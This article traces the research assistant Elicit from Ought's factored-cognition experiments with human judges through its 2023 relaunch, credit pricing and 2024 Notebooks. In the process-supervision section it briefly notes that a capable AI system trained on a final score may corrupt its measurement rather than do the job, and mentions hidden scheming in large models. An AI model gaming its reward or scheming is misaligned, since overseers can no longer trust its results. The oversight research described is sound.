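# Elicit's relaunch around notebooks and the retirement of its original version

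## Ought's idea of splitting up reasoning, and the original Elicit

Elicit is a web-based AI research assistant that uses language models to find academic papers and extract their findings and study details. It began at Ought, a nonprofit research lab founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller that worked on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. In September 2023, Ought spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose (Ought, 2023). The new company replaced the original product in two steps, releasing a rebuilt version with a few fixed workflows that same month and adding Notebooks, pages on which users chain research steps one after another, on 29 March 2024.

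Ought, an alignment lab, built a literature search tool because of a gap in machine learning. Developers know how to train a system when success is easy to measure, as in a game of Go, but mostly don't know how when it's hard to measure. In a 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller used the example of someone deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. One adviser says no because the risks outweigh the benefits, and another says yes because the surgery pays for itself over ten years. The person can't tell which answer is better, because the outcome may take years to appear and checking an adviser's full reasoning requires knowledge the person lacks. An adviser who cares only about a fee therefore has no particular reason to give the better answer. The same problem applies to a machine trained to maximize a reward signal.

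### Factored cognition

Ought's proposed solution was factored cognition, the idea that people or machines can answer a hard question by splitting it into small tasks, and can solve and check each task with little context. Ought's web page for the project, *Factored Cognition*, opens with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes to answer a question and may hand up to 100 tasks to copies of herself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but its answer reaches her immediately. If every copy can in turn use 100 copies of its own, the bottom of the tree has 10,000 workers, none of whom thinks for more than 15 minutes. If such a tree can answer hard questions, developers can record how people do the small tasks, train a model to imitate them, and run the model over and over. This way of training AI is central to iterated distillation and amplification, an approach to alignment by the researcher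 Paul Christiano.

Stuhlmüller's talk shows how splitting up reasoning helps a person check something too long to read. Project Habakkuk was a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. A judge who hasn't read the long Wikipedia article about it has to decide whether, according to the article, the plan could have worked. One answer is that it had fundamental problems, and the other is that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. Both sound plausible, so the judge asks for an argument and learns that the television show *MythBusters* built a boat from pykrete. The judge then asks how strong that argument is, and one reply is that it is weak because the show's makers doubted that the method would work at scale. To check that reply, the judge compares two quotations. One is about pykrete being bulletproof,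 and the other describes a small boat and the doubts about a full-sized carrier. The judge can easily see that the second settles the point, and can apply the result to the original question after reading only a few sentences of the article.

### People in place of machines

Language models could not yet do this kind of reasoning in 2018, so Ought tested the idea on people. Ought (2018) described two sets of trials in its year-end update. In the first, 7 to 10 participants at a time, from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations, met online for seven one-hour sessions. Nearly all the sessions used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. A participant saw one fragment of a problem, generally for 90 seconds, and could answer it or split it further. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to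 two hours this way, and the groups finished only a few.

The second set of trials used a relay instead of a tree. Each participant worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for 10 minutes, then left notes for the next person. They made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles and solved 4. It is hard to attribute the low success rate to splitting up the work, since some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either. Looking back on the year, Ought said factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

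In March 2019 the lab switched participants from producing answers to judging answers that others had produced, on the reasoning that checking an answer is easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Ought (2019) described the design that October. A judge had to say what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, never the whole review. Two experts had read all of it, one honest and the other trying to trick the judge into a wrong answer. Experts were allowed to mislead the judge as long as they didn't misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question produced two competing answers, and a different judge chose between them under the same rules, until some judge could decide without asking anything further. Jungwon Byun, who joined Ought in June 2019 and later ran Elicit with Stuhlmüller, said in Latent Space's 2024 podcast episode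 *Supervise the Process of AI Research* that the judges stood for future humans overseeing an AI system that can read far more than they can.

Ought had not shown by October that the method worked reliably. Good questioning strategies did not emerge from play, though the lab had hoped they would. The trees also grew very large. One involved 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments to 22 people, and had no answer after more than two months.

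Ought (2020) followed with a smaller, tidier experiment, published in January as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of sub-claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine it. Each judge saw one step of the argument, and a claim passed only if the judges accepted every step. Ought analysed 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, accuracy rose to 0.69. The method passed only 1 of the 25 false claims, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

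Even that result is fragile. Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, and two other settings it reported gave 0.59 and 0.55. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. A single level of argument had already reached 0.65, too close to the two-level result for the data to show that the second level helped, yet the whole theory depends on further splitting being worthwhile. One failure involved the false claim that a film featured high-school activists, supported by quotations that called the characters "kids" and "brats". A reader of the full review would know that they were adults, but the evidence was scattered across the text and would not fit into a short rebuttal.

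### From forecasts to papers

In an online question-and-answer session in August 2022, Ought's staff gave a practical reason why they had moved from experiments to a product. When an experiment failed, they found it hard to know whether splitting up the reasoning had failed or whether they had picked a poor task to try it on. With a product, users would bring real tasks.

The original Elicit was a forecasting assistant. Users entered their beliefs about a question, such as the probability that a number would fall in a certain range, and Elicit turned them into a probability distribution that, according to a talk by Ought, captured those beliefs as well as possible. It accepted overlapping ranges and percentages that did not add up. Users could also break a question into components, attach notes and keep every earlier version of a prediction. Ought (2020) chose forecasting partly because long-term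 forecasts give a model no quick feedback to learn from, which made them a good test of methods like factored cognition. In 2020 users still did most of the thinking, but the lab hoped that language models would eventually propose the whole breakdown of a question for a user to accept or reject.

After some months of this, Byun told Latent Space, the team realized that people were getting stuck on the research that came first, not on turning their beliefs into probabilities. Another factor was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do many different jobs from a written prompt. In 2021 Ought made Elicit a general research assistant and tried out several small tools, including ones for finding experts in a field and asking better research questions. It also tried a way of chaining tools together, which did not work out. On a nearly blank landing page, Ought asked people why they were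 signing up. Byun remembers everyone answering "literature review", but *Elicit: Language Models as Research Assistants*, the plan Ought published in April 2022, put the share at around 30%, still by far the largest category.

The founders had considered literature review before the forecasting version but decided against it because they expected many others to build the same thing. Byun still found the prospect frightening. Stuhlmüller wrote a first version over a weekend. It took a question, such as how creatine affects cognition, and returned a list of claims from papers, but both the claims and the papers were often irrelevant. The team printed examples and stuck them on the wall to shame itself into improving the results. By April 2022, more than 1,500 people were using Elicit every month.

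### Supervising the process

The case for literature review rested on process supervision as well as demand. Process supervision means checking or training an AI system on the steps it takes, and not only on its final answer. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Ought, 2022) argues for this approach. Systems are usually trained by adjusting all their parts together until some final score goes up. But a score is a stand-in for what people want, and a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the job. There is also no such score for questions about the far future.

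People trust many things without having seen the outcome. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Ought thought of literature review in the same way. Someone wondering whether to take iron supplements can make the question more precise, search for candidate papers, and check whether each one studied similar people, whether it was a randomized trial and how biased it might be. They then discard the papers that fail and summarize the rest, or broaden the question and search again if none are left. A person can check each of these steps, and a developer can collect human examples of each to train a model. Process supervision therefore depends on factored cognition, which means breaking a big question into small steps like these. Medicine already had a written procedure to copy, the systematic review, in which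 a team searches exhaustively and extracts the same details from every study.

Ought openly acknowledged that training a whole system on its final score can almost always beat a modular design on any one metric, and that such training had already done so in computer vision and language processing. At the 2022 question session, a commenter asked why the small models inside the system should be any better aligned than a big one. Ought replied that smaller models leave less room for hidden scheming and that narrow tasks are easier to test. It conceded that it could not avoid end-to-end training altogether and claimed only an improvement at the margin.

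### How the original Elicit answered a question

A user typed in a question, and Elicit looked for papers in the data of Semantic Scholar, a free academic search service. Elicit worked best on questions about the effect of X on Y. Stuhlmüller thinks the earliest version probably used Semantic Scholar's search function too. Ought later built its own search engine because Semantic Scholar's matched meanings poorly. After the search, language models ranked the papers by how likely each was to answer the question, even if it shared no keywords with the question.

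For each of the top papers, a model used the abstract to write one short sentence answering the user's question. GPT-3 sometimes made things up, even though it could have copied the most relevant sentence from the abstract. Ought trained it further on sample answers, which made its sentences more relevant but at first also made fabrications more frequent. Better training data then reduced the fabrications. Early in 2023, an intern rebuilt the summarizer around a written list of what makes a good summary, adapting a method that the AI company Anthropic had recently published.

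Elicit put the results in a table with one row per paper. Each column answered one question about every paper, such as how many participants it had, which region it covered, what dose it tested or what limitations it had. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University who had used Elicit since December 2021, called this table "a killer feature" in a review from about April 2023. Users could add their own columns (Tay added "Dataset used"), and clicking an answer opened the paper with the supporting passage highlighted. In September 2022 Ought added a summary of the top four papers. Elicit also had a separate list of tasks, which were small language-model tools for single jobs such as brainstorming research questions or rephrasing a sentence. The list lasted until the new version of 2023. One researcher used the literature review with the rephrasing and summarizing tasks to put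 together a review for publication.

Much of this was ordinary search. Users would have known the paper database, the filters for date and study type, and the button that followed citations from starred papers from other academic tools. The ranking was a newer kind of search, but it showed users only the order of the papers, with no intermediate steps to inspect. Elicit applied factored cognition in the table. Ten papers and five columns made fifty small questions, and a user could check each answer separately against a highlighted passage. Some columns broke their questions into further steps. Tay describes Ought working out where a human expert would look for signs of a placebo, such as the description of the trial arms, and then getting the models to repeat those steps. A scheduling program tracked dependencies between tasks, ran independent tasks in parallel and sent back partial results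 as they came in.

But Ought's staff had done the splitting in advance. Every question went through the same literature review, a chain of about ten subtasks. The April 2022 plan left for later a system that would draw up its own procedure for a question, such as one about caffeine and longevity, and let the researcher adjust it. The original Elicit also had no equivalent of the second expert in the 2019 experiments, who was paid to mislead and thereby expose weak answers, so users had to question the answers themselves.

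### What it got wrong

They had reason to be. Ought (2022) warned in its guide to using Elicit responsibly that nobody had explicitly trained the underlying models to be faithful to a text. Asked about this in the comments on its plan, Ought said it had reduced misrepresentations to about 10%, which it called "obviously still unacceptable". A year later Tay had seen a few cases in which the four-paper summary made up what a paper said. He guessed that the summary was roughly 70% accurate, but knew of no study that had measured it. Ought's figure was for its models' faithfulness in 2022 and Tay's was for a summary that Ought added afterwards, so the two don't show a decline.

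Elicit's searches also missed papers. One participant in the 2022 question session tried a couple of searches in fields they knew and found that several studies were missing. A reader of the plan had given up using Elicit for AI alignment because much of that literature is on web forums that Elicit did not cover.

Tay's own test question was whether Google Scholar alone is enough for a systematic review. Elicit found the key papers and correctly summarized each in one sentence, including two from 2013 that reach opposite conclusions. It didn't explain why they disagree, so a reader who relied on the summaries wouldn't have known which paper to believe. One checked whether Google Scholar had papers its authors already knew by title, while the other considered what happens when a researcher has to find the papers by keyword.

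## The new version of September 2023 and the end of the old one

On 25 September 2023 Elicit launched its rebuilt product and announced that it had left Ought and raised $9 million in seed funding. Ought had sold Elicit's intellectual property to the new company, and most of Ought's staff had joined it.

### The sale

Elicit's founders were now on the buying side, so the decision to sell fell to three Ought directors who had no conflicting interest in the new company: Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Paul Christiano. According to Ought, they took advice from nonprofit lawyers and had the intellectual property independently valued. They decided to sell because a company could raise money and scale up the work, and because Ought received shares in Elicit, which in the board's view made the sale prudent for Ought on financial grounds alone. The directors didn't give the price or the size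 of the stake in their statement, so outsiders can't check whether the sale was financially prudent.

The directors also appealed to Ought's mission. Elicit would keep using machine learning to help people reach good answers to hard questions, and they thought it might be important to keep that ability as advanced as the technology allowed. That is expensive, and Ought had no settled way to pay for it. In its 2022 question session, *AMA Ought*, the lab's staff said they were trying out donations from researchers who used Elicit and might launch more commercial products alongside it, such as an interface for organizations to run Elicit on their own documents. A year later, all of Elicit became a commercial product. Ought's board expected the nonprofit to do very little for the next few years, and said it might resume activities if Elicit returned profits to its investors.

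Stuhlmüller told Latent Space that many venture capitalists thought researchers had no money and suggested building a legal assistant instead. He answered that research and development is a huge part of the economy, so a tool that substantially speeds up discovery must eventually be worth a lot. Fifty Years, a fund that invests in science-heavy startups, led the round. Elicit also named several individual backers, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and Thomas Ebeling, a former chief executive of the drug company Novartis. At the time, more than 200,000 researchers were using Elicit every month, up from about 1,500 in April 2022, though none of them had yet had to pay.

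Byun said the change of legal form was "really not that eventful", because the team had already been releasing features every week as a nonprofit. The new version was a bigger adjustment for users.

### The two versions side by side

Becker (2023), in *Elicit Toolsheet*, a guide from the University of Rostock in Germany, described the original in July and the new version, then called Elicit Beta, in September. The main differences were these:

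| | Original Elicit | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | GPT-3 and FLAN-T5, an open model from Google | GPT-4, OpenAI's successor to GPT-3 |
| Price | Free after registration | 5,000 free credits, then from $5 for another 5,000 |
| Searching for papers | Literature review table | "Find papers" workflow |
| The user's own PDFs | Upload possible | Separate workflow for up to 100 files |
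| Concepts across papers | No such tool | "List of concepts" workflow |
| Brainstorming, rephrasing and similar tasks | Available | Removed |

The technical break was less clean than it looks in the first row. In April 2024 Stuhlmüller said that Elicit sent perhaps as many queries to open models as to closed ones like GPT-4. Elicit spent more on the closed models because it used them mainly where no open model was capable enough. The one-sentence summaries of abstracts still came from the open model that Elicit's intern had trained in early 2023. Byun thought GPT-4 had made Elicit more accurate and able to answer harder questions, but that the product had already taken shape by the time GPT-4 arrived. GPT-4 did make it possible to extract data from tables in papers.

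"Find papers" was the old literature review under a new name. In a launch-day post reproduced by DailyAI, Elicit assured users that they would still find the Elicit they knew under "Find papers". The original version had also let users upload PDFs, according to a State University of New York listing, but the new version made uploading a separate procedure. Researchers who had already collected their papers could upload them and go straight to the columns.

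Columns had also become more flexible. SMU Libraries, at Tay's university in Singapore, said in a recap of an Elicit webinar that users could give a custom column a name, a description and instructions for what to extract. Elicit marked doubtful answers as "low accuracy". Stuhlmüller later said that in some cases one model answers the question and a different model rates how confident to be in the answer. The second model slightly resembles the second expert in Ought's 2019 experiments, but it rates the answer rather than arguing against it. One of Latent Space's hosts objected that when he had asked models how sure they were, they had made up the uncertainty as well. Byun replied that Elicit had found the ratings fairly well calibrated, depending on the model. Elicit also published an infographic on the accuracy of its extractions and the time they saved. SMU Libraries called the figures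 impressive on paper but found very little detail on how Elicit had obtained them.

### Listing concepts

With the original Elicit, someone who wanted to know everything creatine does had to guess the effects and search for each one, or read through the table and sort the findings by hand. In the new version, the user could ask "What are all of the effects of creatine?", which was one of Elicit's examples. Another example asked for every dataset researchers had used to study logical reasoning.

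To answer, Elicit finds dozens of relevant papers, extracts data from each one, groups the data and summarizes the groups. The result is a table of concepts, whereas "Find papers" gives a table of papers. For creatine, one entry might be muscle strength and another memory. Santa Clara University's *Finding Sources Elicit*, a guide for students, explains that each concept comes with links to its sources and the quotations that support it. Byun's reason for building this was that researchers often want a list of arguments, effects or techniques rather than a list of the papers that contain them.

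This took Ought's splitting of questions a step further. The original version had left users to combine the small answers in the table themselves. Elicit now did some of that for them, and the quotations let them check whether a paper belonged under a given effect. But the quotations couldn't show whether the list was complete, because an effect that Elicit overlooked would have no entry and therefore no quotation. Although Elicit promised a comprehensive list, the workflow read dozens of papers from a database of roughly 200 million, and users had already found that its searches missed studies.

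### Paying by credits

Every user would notice the change in price, which Becker explained as a way to secure the tool's future development. Until July 2024, Elicit metered its workflows in credits, which roughly tracked how much text its models had to process. An average paper search used about 80 credits, so the 5,000 free credits covered about 60 searches.

Other work used up the credits much faster. According to a later Elicit help page, a list of concepts took 500 to 2,500 credits, so the free allowance of 5,000 covered between two and ten lists. Elicit also charged 30 to 100 credits for each answer in an added column, which meant charging for each of the small pieces into which Ought had wanted to split reasoning. A table of ten papers with five added columns, which had been free in the original version, could therefore use from 1,500 credits to the entire allowance.

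Stuhlmüller thought different questions deserved very different amounts of computing. Someone curious about creatine after just hearing of it needs a quick, cheap answer, while a team that would otherwise pay people to do a systematic review can justify spending a great deal. He wanted users to be able to pay more for better answers, which he thought most AI products didn't allow. Byun described the resulting tiers, in which casual users got summaries of abstracts from an inexpensive open model, columns cost more, and a high-accuracy mode that could also read tables cost the most.

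Sources disagree about whether the free credits came every month or only once. Becker wrote in September 2023 that users received 5,000 each month. According to Elicit's help page, which mentions Notebooks and so probably dates from 2024, users received 5,000 once, at sign-up, and the credits lasted a year. Only subscribers to the paid plan, Elicit Plus, got a monthly allowance. Becker may have misunderstood the offer, or Elicit may have made it less generous. The second explanation has some support because the rules for buying more credits did change. In Becker's account anyone who ran out could buy more, but according to the later help page only Plus subscribers could. The difference was large for a regular user, since 5,000 credits covered about 60 searches.

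Plus cost $12 a month and came with 12,000 credits, according to an email that Elicit sent to users, probably in January 2024. Subscribers also got the high-accuracy mode and summaries of eight papers instead of four. That mode used 200 to 500 credits an answer, so a month's credits would fill a single column for 24 to 60 papers. The email also listed exporting results to a spreadsheet or a reference manager as a benefit of Plus. Becker's July guide had listed the same exports as part of the free original, so "Find papers" did not fully preserve the original Elicit.

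In Elicit's *How We Launch a User-facing Feature Every Week*, written in early 2024, Byun reported that Elicit was earning revenue at a rate of $1 million a year four months after subscriptions began. If all of it came from Plus subscriptions at the listed price, Elicit had around 7,000 to 8,000 subscribers, or about 4% of its monthly users.

### Removing the tasks and closing the original

The new version had no replacement for the original's list of tasks. Becker reports that Elicit's developers said in an email that the function might come back at some point.

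In September 2023 Elicit removed its existing brainstorming features, although Ought had planned to expand beyond literature review. Ought's *What Elicit looks like* (2022) presented literature review as a starting point, to be followed by tools for evaluating project directions and breaking down research questions, and eventually by help with organizational planning and personal decisions. James Brady, Elicit's head of engineering, had also called literature review only a small part of the goal. He wanted to add ways to brainstorm research directions, find critiques and identify possible collaborators.

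Elicit gave no public reason for this in its launch announcement, but there are a few possible ones. The tasks had always been secondary, and Ought had described answering questions from research as the main focus of the original version. They also fitted badly with the idea of checkable work, since a brainstormed question can't be checked against a passage in a paper. And ChatGPT, released by OpenAI in November 2022, could rephrase a sentence or suggest research questions. Low use is another possible explanation, but there is no evidence for it, and Elicit may not have known how much the tasks were used. Byun admitted in early 2024 that the team had put too little effort into monitoring whether people used its features.

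According to Becker's September guide, the old version would keep working for a while after the beta opened to everyone, and Elicit would probably shut it down around the end of the month. If the new version opened to everyone only on 25 September, this plan gave users less than a week with both. It is unclear whether Elicit kept to that date, because there seems to be no public closing notice and the update log on its help site (Elicit, 2026) goes back only to 29 January 2024. The original is sometimes called "Elicit Classic", but that name does not appear in the launch announcement, the help page on credits or the update log.

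Elicit did not explain the shutdown in its announcement either. The launch-day post comes closest to a reason, because if "Find papers" really was the old Elicit, most users had little need for a second copy. Cost is the more obvious explanation, though this is an inference. Even in early 2024 only seven people worked directly on the weekly releases, and keeping two versions would have meant fixing faults in both. The original was also free, so anyone who ran out of credits could have gone back to it and kept searching while Elicit paid for the computing.

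## How Notebooks worked and why Elicit built them

In the September 2023 version of Elicit, users could search for papers and add columns to the resulting table, but each new question required a new search with its own table. No workflow combined the papers from both searches, so someone who wanted the evidence for and against a claim had to merge the two sets outside Elicit. The staff also needed to build a new workflow for each new kind of research they wanted to support. Byun told Latent Space that when the team thought about helping machine learning researchers in late 2022, it wanted to make Elicit general enough to cover many workflows instead of building three more.

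Ought wanted to build a general tool before Elicit was a company. In March 2022 it wrote that it would identify the building blocks of research, such as search and classification, and then let users string them together. In its plan a month later, Ought gave the example of a researcher who would search the papers in her own reference manager, extract the open research directions they mention, rephrase those as questions, and search academic databases to see whether anyone had worked on them. Ought planned to start on this in late 2022 and expected users to be automating their own workflows by 2024.

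### Four attempts at a general design

Byun called Notebooks the team's fourth try. The tries began in early 2021 with composite tasks, in which GPT-3 brainstormed research questions and then split each one into subquestions. Ought's *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant*, a December 2020 call for volunteers, describes a simpler form of the idea. The assistant offered a set of "actions", one of which broke a vague query into more concrete subquestions. Users could also create an action by giving a few examples, and Elicit would apply it to thousands of publications.

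Composite tasks arranged such steps in a tree, which could grow quickly. Ten questions with ten subquestions each make a hundred subquestions to read before any are answered. Byun said the design didn't work and was "kind of overwhelming". Ought had seen the same growth in its 2019 work with people, when one question turned into 195 assignments.

In late 2022 the team tried again with the opposite approach. The literature review table was working by then, so they looked for a small set of parts that could be combined for many kinds of research. According to Byun, the trouble this time was that they never narrowed the problem enough.

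Early in 2023 they noticed that computational notebooks, which programmers already used, were close to what they wanted. A notebook is a page made of cells, and Jupyter is the best-known example. A programmer writes a few lines of code in a cell, runs it, sees the result underneath, and can use that result in later cells. Byun liked that notebooks are open-ended but made of dependable parts, and she thought one cell was about the right amount of work to give a language model. They could also copy a lot from existing notebook designs. Byun counted four attempts but described only two designs before this one, so the count probably includes an early notebook that never reached users.

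More than a year passed before the release. In the meantime, Elicit launched its three fixed workflows, the kind of product the team had been trying to move beyond. The workflows became the notebook's first building blocks. In early 2024, Elicit promised paying subscribers that they would be the first to test several more, including parallel searches and chat. All users got Notebooks on 29 March.

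### A notebook, step by step

Byun had demonstrated the design a month earlier at a webinar for Singapore Management University. Her example was the effect of screen time on children (Tay, 2024, *Recap of AI powered search tool*).

The user begins with an ordinary search, asking what positive effects screen time has on children, and Elicit returns the usual table of papers. Richard (2025) explains in *ELICIT.COM*, a guide from the Université Laval library in Quebec, that this first action creates the notebook. The user could also start with one of the other two workflows, extracting data from PDFs or listing concepts.

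The user then adds a second search, for the negative effects, and its table appears on the same page. She ticks the papers she wants in both tables, and Elicit makes a new table from them. The old version lacked this step, which matters for a disputed subject like this one because a search for benefits ranks papers by how well they answer a question about benefits, so the harms may hardly appear.

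Columns work on the combined table as they did before. The user can choose from more than 30 ready-made columns, such as participant age or funding source, or write her own. Byun thought users were overlooking columns that sort papers into categories. For example, a column could label each study as prospective, retrospective or a case study, and the user could then filter the table by that label. For screen time, this would separate studies that followed children over several years from those that looked back at old records.

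Two other steps work on papers the user selects. One summarizes their abstracts in a paragraph, which Byun suggested using to help decide which papers to keep. The other is a chat, in which the user can compare papers, group them by topic, ask what a term means or have Elicit criticize a study. In Tay's test, the original Elicit had left a disagreement between two papers unexplained. A user could now select both papers and ask about the disagreement in the chat.

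A video tutorial transcribed in GoTranscript's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Elicit.ai* goes through the full menu: find papers, extract data, list concepts, chat, summarize abstracts, and make a new table. The last three stay grey until the user has selected some papers. Byun had also previewed a "group by" step, which would have sorted the papers by the contents of a column, such as methodology. That step is not in the menu or in Elicit's launch announcement, *Introducing Notebooks* (2024).

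Elicit limited chat to eight papers at a time for Plus subscribers and four for free users, according to its launch email, *Chat with papers, select papers to summarize, run multiple queries at once*. A subscriber with forty studies in a table could therefore discuss only a fifth of them at once. For subscribers, chat also used a paper's full text when Elicit had it. Elicit charged no credits for two new ways of connecting steps, combining papers into a new table and summarizing selected abstracts, but it still charged credits for added columns.

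### The reasons for a notebook

Elicit's founders described their product values as systematic, transparent and unbounded, and Latent Space's hosts used the same three words to explain why the company had chosen notebooks. Some of these values fit the notebook design better than others. The hosts used "systematic" to mean that a user can take an instruction that works on one paper and apply it to hundreds by making it a column. But the original Elicit was already built around columns, so this didn't require notebooks.

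Transparency was a better reason to build notebooks. A published literature review usually shows little of the search behind its conclusions, whereas a notebook keeps the queries, selections and tables on one page. The hosts imagined researchers sharing these pages so that others could follow their thinking. At launch, notebooks were mainly useful to their owners because Elicit did not add sharing until September 2024.

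Notebooks were new because they were "unbounded". Research tends to lead from one question to another, and a notebook has room for the next question. Byun wanted to turn researchers into "data scientists of text", who would extract claims and evidence from PDFs, then recombine and analyse them as analysts do with numbers. Stuhlmüller also used "unbounded" for his idea that users should be able to pay more for better answers. Notebooks did little to support that idea beyond letting users add more steps.

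A chatbot is open-ended too, and Stuhlmüller raised the comparison himself on the podcast. He granted that the two look alike, since in both the user enters something, gets a result and continues, but he said a notebook also defines a process. A data analyst can write one that reads a file, extracts some figures and draws a chart, test it on a small file, and then run it on a much bigger one. He wanted researchers to be able to test a process on a few papers, check whether it reaches the right conclusions, and then run it on 10,000. A chat is better suited to quick exchanges. Elicit's own publicity blurred this distinction somewhat when, a week after the launch, Byun told users in an email from Elicit that the biggest addition in Notebooks was chat.

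Stuhlmüller thought a notebook differed only in degree from an agent, a system that chooses its own actions. In a notebook "the human" is the agent, because the user decides on each step. Language models could later learn to predict the user's next step. Once a prediction is right 99.9% of the time, he said, there is little reason to wait for the user to click. Templates would be an intermediate stage, since a template is a sequence of steps that people often want together. He hoped users would build and share templates, as programmers share example notebooks.

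### From a few papers to 10,000

Stuhlmüller presented the 10,000-paper run as a vision, and the product Elicit released in 2024 fell far short of it. To do such a run, a user would have had to get that many papers into a notebook, repeat the whole process on them and pay for the answers.

Search was the first obstacle. In late April, Elicit's *Multiple search terms, citation searching, and more* offered to show users how to find hundreds of papers, which it called "an insanely large number". A search displayed eight papers, and users clicked a button to load more. Stuhlmüller said Elicit first retrieved about 400 relevant papers for a query and then ranked them. At that rate, finding 10,000 papers would take at least 25 searches, even if no two searches found the same paper.

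Repeating the process was harder still. In Jupyter, an analyst can point the first cell at a new file and run all the others again. Elicit's launch announcement and emails describe nothing equivalent, and in April Stuhlmüller still spoke of the shareable templates as a hope. In the weeks after the launch, Elicit let users edit queries and save custom columns. Saved columns let a researcher ask the same questions of new papers, but she still had to select the papers, combine tables and write summaries by hand. She could test a single column on five papers and then apply it to five hundred, as in the original Elicit, but she could not do that with a whole notebook.

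At 30 to 100 credits an answer, adding one column for 10,000 papers would have used 300,000 to a million credits, or a Plus subscriber's allowance for two to seven years. Buying the credits was more realistic, and would have cost about $300 to $1,000 at the price Becker reported in September 2023. That is a lot for a student, but a small fraction of the $100,000 that Stuhlmüller suggested a team might spend on paying people to do a systematic review.

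Elicit abolished credits in July 2024, but new limits took their place. The largest standard subscription introduced then covered data extraction from 1,200 uploaded PDFs a year, so 10,000 would have taken more than eight years. According to Elicit's *Screening papers for systematic review*, a notebook could handle about 3,000 screening answers at once, such as three yes-or-no questions about 1,000 papers. This help page must date from September 2024 or later, when Elicit added columns for such questions. Larger reviews had to be split into batches, so three questions about 10,000 papers would take ten batches. Users who found Elicit too slow could export the screening results to a spreadsheet and delete the screening table from the notebook. The notebook was supposed to show their process, but it would then no longer record which papers they had rejected and why.

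Elicit later reached this scale with a different design. In February 2026, it raised the capacity of its Systematic Review workflow to 40,000 papers for its largest customers. That workflow takes users through searching, screening, extracting and writing up in a set order, so it is closer to the fixed procedures of 2023 than to an open page.

### Who splits the question

Notebooks looked like a return to factored cognition, Ought's idea of splitting hard questions into small tasks. A comparison with Ought's album-review experiments of 2019 and with the original Elicit shows how much had changed:

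| | Experiments of 2019 | Original Elicit | Notebooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who splits the question | The judges, by asking further questions | Ought's staff, in advance | The user, one step at a time |
| Size of a step | A choice between two answers, after reading at most 650 characters | One question about one paper | A whole search, table, summary or chat |
| What a person can inspect | Two competing answers and quotations | The passage behind each answer in the table | The order of the steps, and the passages behind answers in tables |
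| Who puts the answers together | The judge who asked the questions | The user, with a summary of four papers | The user, with summaries and chat |

The steps had become much bigger. Stuhlmüller said a building block should be something like a paper search or a list of concepts, with the model's detailed reasoning one level below, where the user could always find it but wouldn't always have to look at it. A search step retrieves hundreds of papers, ranks them and summarizes each one. In a notebook, the user can see that she ran a search and what it returned, but the table doesn't show why one paper came third and another fiftieth, or which relevant papers the search missed.

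Checking an answer had also changed because models could now read longer texts. Early models could read only a short text, so Elicit split a paper into pieces, found the relevant one and had the model answer from it. That way, Elicit knew which passage the model had used. Newer models can read a whole paper at once, so Elicit has to look for the supporting passage afterwards. Byun described this as a change of focus "from breaking down tasks to breaking down the evaluation".

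A good quotation may be enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the answer is right. It is weaker as process supervision, because a passage found afterwards can support an answer that the model reached in some other way. Stuhlmüller said that Elicit would ideally know that the model would not have given the answer without the passage. It could test this by removing the passage and asking again, but that is expensive. He still preferred a chain of steps to giving a model everything at once, because the team can find the step that failed when an answer is wrong.

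A step in a notebook also passes less to the next step than a step in a tree does. The menu lets a user send selected papers to a new table, a summary or a chat, but no step takes a list of questions and searches for each one. The researcher in Ought's 2022 plan, who wanted to turn open research directions into new searches, would have to read the directions in a column and type in every question herself.

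In the comments on that plan, a reader asked whether Elicit could work out caffeine's effect on longevity through mTOR, a protein that caffeine inhibits, even if no study had measured the effect directly. Ought replied that such questions were well suited to being broken into smaller ones. The system would look for an intermediate step on the causal path, find how caffeine affects that step and how that step affects longevity, and combine the answers, taking care over confounding. A user can run both searches in a notebook, but she must know or discover that mTOR is worth asking about, and must judge whether the two sets of findings fit together. The only step in a notebook that could help her reason across them is a chat about at most eight papers.

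When asked about the move from experiments to a product, Stuhlmüller said that "in many ways, the approach is still the same". He said Elicit was still building a structure around language models instead of training one model to do everything, and that if good models had existed in 2017, Ought could have run its experiments on them instead of on people. This is a fair description of how Elicit's staff built the inside of a search or a column, but it fits the notebook less well. Ought's experiments tested whether people who each saw only a fragment of a problem could together reach a sound answer. A notebook's user sees the whole project, chooses every step and draws the conclusion, so even a very successful notebook wouldn't be evidence that factored cognition works.

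Because users split up the work themselves, a notebook grew only when they added a step. This was a clear advantage over composite tasks, which had given people more subquestions than they could deal with. It also left researchers in charge, as Byun and Stuhlmüller had wanted in an essay for the OECD written around 2022, which put the researcher in the "architect's seat" above a team of AI assistants. But in that essay, some of the assistants would help plan the work and delegate parts of it to others. Under the 2022 plan, Elicit would likewise draft a procedure for the researcher to correct. In the notebook of March 2024, researchers had to draft the procedure themselves, which is easiest for people who already know how to do a literature review.

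## How users reacted and what replaced the notebook design

Very few users published an opinion of the September 2023 relaunch or of Notebooks. The sources on the relaunch are a librarian's blog post, a library guide and a study of six students. Those on Notebooks are a librarian's comment on a preview and one video. Forum posts about either are hard to find.

### Credits and lost tasks

In *More GPT thoughts*, the librarian rhedreen recommended "Suggest Search Terms", one of the tasks that Elicit removed in September 2023. Database searches work best with the words an answer would use, such as the Latin name of a species, and students often don't know those words. The post is undated but must predate the relaunch, since the task still existed and Elicit was still free. Rhedreen doubted that Elicit would stay free forever.

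Nobody seems to have published a complaint about losing the tasks or the old version. Elicit's developers had said the tasks might return, but the update log on Elicit's help site (Elicit, 2026) has no entry for them.

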